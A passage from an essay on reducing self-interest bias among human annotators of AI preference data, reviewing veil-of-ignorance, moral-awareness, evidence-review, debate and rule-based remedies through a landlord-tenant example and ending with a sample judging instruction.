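Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, used a real veil, under which people didn't yet know their own position. They recruited 2,508 people for five studies of a game in which a group of four harvested trees with help from an AI assistant. Some positions in the group produced much larger harvests than others. Each participant chose whether the assistant should help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping players who were already doing well. (The other three players were computer programs.)

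In four of the studies, people who didn't know their position chose to help the disadvantaged more often than people who did. In a study with 890 participants, the veil multiplied the odds of that choice by 2.6, which would raise its share from 50 to 72 percent, for example. In the fifth study, with 235 participants, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the two principles with "Principle A" and "Principle B", and the veil had no clear effect. The veil may work partly by making people respond to words such as "disadvantaged", but a study of this size could have missed a moderate effect.

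The researchers then moved participants to new positions and asked them to choose again. In the study with 890 participants, some who had chosen to help the disadvantaged would now lose by it. Among them, 66 percent of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30 percent of those who had known their position. The veil had no similar effect on people who had chosen the largest harvest and would now lose by it. Only 29 percent of one group and 33 percent of the other kept that principle.

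This matters for annotation because a landlord can only imagine not knowing that he is one. The experiment suggests that people can stand by a principle they chose impartially once they know their position, at least if they consider the principle fair. Participants behind the veil mentioned fairness more often when they explained their choices. Weidinger and colleagues take this as evidence that fairness influenced the choices, but participants gave their explanations afterwards, and Wu's experiment showed how readily people justify choices they never made.

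### Whether the veil favors a moral theory

Critics can object that the veil replaces a judge's bias with the bias of whoever designed the exercise. Rawls thought people behind the veil would protect whoever ended up worst off, while the economist John Harsanyi thought they would choose the highest average benefit. Greene, Huang and Bazerman, in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, argue that their results support consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its outcomes. The choices of Weidinger's participants were closer to what Rawls expected.

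Greene and his coauthors' exercise partly builds in the answer, because its first step asks only which outcome people would want for themselves. Someone who believes that a hospital must treat people in the order they arrive, whatever the outcome, cannot say so until the second step. By then, she has worked out that this rule gives her fewer years of life.

Bruno, Spoto and colleagues (2023) showed in *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* that even small changes to the veil alter people's choices. They asked 239 Italians how a self-driving car should act when a crash threatens its passenger and three pedestrians. The options were to save the most people, improve the odds of whoever was least likely to survive, or protect the passenger.

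| What participants knew | Save the most people | Raise the lowest chance | Protect the passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the chances of survival | 64% | 33% | 4% |
| Which chances went with which role, but not their own role | 52% | 42% | 6% |
| That they were the passenger | 28% | 44% | 28% |
| That they were a pedestrian | 72% | 23% | 5% |

The last two rows show how strongly people favored themselves once they knew their role. The first two rows also differ, although nobody knew their own role in either. Labeling the roles made people more willing to share the risk and less willing to sacrifice the passenger. Everyone answered in the same order, so part of this difference could come from having answered before.

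A developer must also decide whom to include behind the veil. Suppose that withholding rent would cost the landlord $900, and that restoring the heating would be worth $300 to each person in the apartment. If the developer counts only the tenant and the landlord, a judge has an even chance of being either, so withholding rent would cost her $450 on average and bring her an average benefit of $150. If the developer also counts the tenant's partner and two children, the average cost falls to $180 and the average benefit rises to $240. A self-interested judge would therefore oppose withholding rent when only two people are counted and favor it when all five are.

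*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) similarly predicts that people behind the veil of ignorance would choose different principles for AI in a company's consumer service than for AI in healthcare or welfare. The exercise can still be useful, but a developer should publish the odds and the list of people affected, since choosing each is a moral decision.

### Less selfish and less alike

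Prompting judges to think about morality can also make them disagree more. *Moral awareness polarizes people's fairness judgments* (Kurschilgen, 2023) reports an experiment in which one person could give up money to change another's payment. Some participants said what they thought was morally right before learning which role they would have. Those then assigned to decide were 92 percent more willing to give up money than people who hadn't been asked, but their choices were 33 percent more polarized. About 47 percent of the deciders thought it right to increase the total, even if that increased inequality. Another 18 percent favored equality, 18 percent favored helping whoever had less, and 14 percent thought it right to be selfish.

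Kurschilgen explains this with a model in which everyone has the same financial reason to choose selfishly, but their moral ideals favour different choices. The model also includes the wish to fit in, which this example ignores. If two people's ideals are 10 points apart on some scale and each gives money and morality equal weight, their choices will be 5 points apart. If they give morality three times as much weight as money, their choices will be 7.5 points apart.

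If a developer measures data quality by how often judges agree, the measured quality could fall even as the judges become less selfish. The developer should instead check whether people with opposite stakes have moved closer together, while allowing for disagreement within each group.

### Evidence from both sides

People sometimes disagree because they know different facts. In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) had online workers rate how misleading 368 news articles were. One group only read each article. A second also had to search for evidence and submit a link to the best evidence they found. A third reviewed up to four of these links, chosen to include the most popular ones among liberals, moderates and conservatives.

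For each article, the researchers averaged the ratings of 18 liberals and of 18 conservatives. The correlation between the two averages was 0.82 without research, 0.88 when people searched for themselves and 0.90 when they reviewed links from all sides. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two groups' ratings rose and fell exactly together. For political articles in one of the two collections, the correlation rose from 0.69 to about 0.8 with either kind of research, but in the other collection it barely changed.

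People who searched for themselves may have improved partly because the workers who qualified for that harder task were more conscientious. Only 28 percent of those assigned to it completed the qualifying test, compared with 41 percent of those who only read the articles. Conscientiousness is less likely to explain the improvement in the group that reviewed links, because 39 percent of the people assigned to that group qualified and it had the highest correlation.

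Agreement between the parties didn't guarantee accuracy. A group of about 15 workers who had searched for themselves predicted a professional journalist's rating as well as a panel of three other journalists did, but even a group of 54 who had reviewed the same few links predicted it less well. Resnick and colleagues suspect that the shared links led people to make the same mistakes, and they suggest combining the two methods.

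A developer could use such a combination in the rent case. The landlord would first look up the local law himself, then read one page from a landlords' association and one from a tenants' association. This could correct him if he wrongly believed that tenants may never withhold rent, but it would do less to change how much weight he gives to a landlord's income. Research also takes time, and Resnick and colleagues raised the pay per article from 50 cents to $1.

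In an AI debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides between them. A landlord judging a dispute with a tenant would then not have to think of the tenant's arguments himself. On a factual question, a developer can test whether debate helps people with strong prior beliefs reach the right answer, but on a contested moral question the developer could learn only whether the debate changed their minds. The landlord can also hear both models and still find the one that agrees with him more convincing. If debate reduces the effect of his stake, his verdicts should move closer to those of tenants who read the same debate.

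### How much freedom to leave judges

A developer can give judges less freedom instead of preparing them to use it well. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call annotators' freedom to decide which output is better "alignment discretion". In their example, a user feels tired and has trouble concentrating, and annotators could reasonably follow any of three principles. One annotator might put accuracy first and prefer an answer that lists possible illnesses, including frightening ones. Another might prefer an answer that sends the user to a doctor, and a third might prefer one that reduces the user's anxiety.

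Buyl and his coauthors measured annotators' discretion in two datasets of safety judgments, including HH-RLHF, and concluded that annotators had too much of it and often used it arbitrarily. They also found that reward models could learn to rank principles much as the annotators had, but that the chatbots trained with those reward models didn't necessarily do so. Limiting annotators' discretion therefore doesn't by itself determine how the finished chatbot will weigh those principles.

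A developer could remove much of the landlord's discretion with a rule such as "if the law allows a tenant to withhold rent, prefer the answer that explains how", and then check his choices against it. In Laux's experiment, detailed rules brought annotators' judgments closer to those of the person who wrote the rules.

Giving annotators a rule makes them less flexible. Buyl and colleagues compare annotators to courtroom judges, who need to be consistent but also handle cases that lawmakers didn't foresee. Suppose the tenant mentions that she is applying for a mortgage and that any dispute over rent could ruin her chances. A landlord who has checked many rental histories might see the danger, but under the rule he has to ignore it. Two sound principles can also conflict, and a rule that settles the conflict in advance will settle it badly in some cases. A rule can also reflect the interests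 of whoever wrote it, as a company's written principles can.

An intermediate option is to let judges rank the relevant considerations themselves before they see the case. This makes it harder for the landlord to notice which answer keeping agreements favors and then decide that it matters most. Weidinger's results give this some indirect support, since people chose more impartially when they picked a principle before learning whom it would help. But the landlord would already know that he is a landlord, so the developer should mix rent cases with others and not announce which kind comes next.

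### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Bias it addresses | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining self-interest bias | Leniency that people don't notice | Helped in one study by Lu and colleagues, but not in another | A minute or two of reading |
| Requiring a justification | Careless or one-sided thinking | Did not reduce self-interest bias in the studies by Lu and colleagues | Writing time |
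| Listing objections to one's own choice | One-sided search for reasons | Brought opposing litigants' expectations closer together | Writing time |
| Veil of ignorance | Favoring one's own position | Shifted judgments in several experiments, but the wording influences which theory wins | An extra question, and more confused participants |
| Evidence from both sides | One-sided knowledge of the facts | Reduced partisan differences on news articles in the experiment by Resnick and colleagues, but unevenly | Twice the pay per item |
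| AI debate | Overlooking the other side's arguments | Hard to check on moral questions | Reading time, and two models to run |
| Narrower rules | Choosing whichever principle suits oneself | Detailed rules improved agreement with their author | Less flexibility, and more power for the author |

Below is a sample instruction for judging rent disputes when the developer wants impartial evidence rather than a vote. It combines the more promising remedies, but the combination is untested. The developer should therefore give it to a random half of its landlords and tenants, give the rest a plain question, and check whether landlords' and tenants' judgments differ less in the first group.

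> You will read a person's question and two possible answers, then decide which answer is fairer to everyone it affects. Please don't try to guess what we or other judges would choose. Your pay is the same whichever answer you pick. Before you open the case, rank these considerations by importance: people's health and safety, people's income, keeping agreements, and following the law. Then open the case, look up the relevant law, and read the two linked pages, one from a landlords' association and one from a tenants' association. Next, imagine that you have an equal chance of being each person listed at the top of the case. Which answer would you want the user to receive? People often judge more leniently when they, or people like them, stand to gain. With that in mind, which answer do you think is fairer? You may choose "about equal", and this choice need not match your previous one. Finally,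 in one or two sentences, write the strongest objection to your choice that someone on the losing side could make. You may then change your choice.
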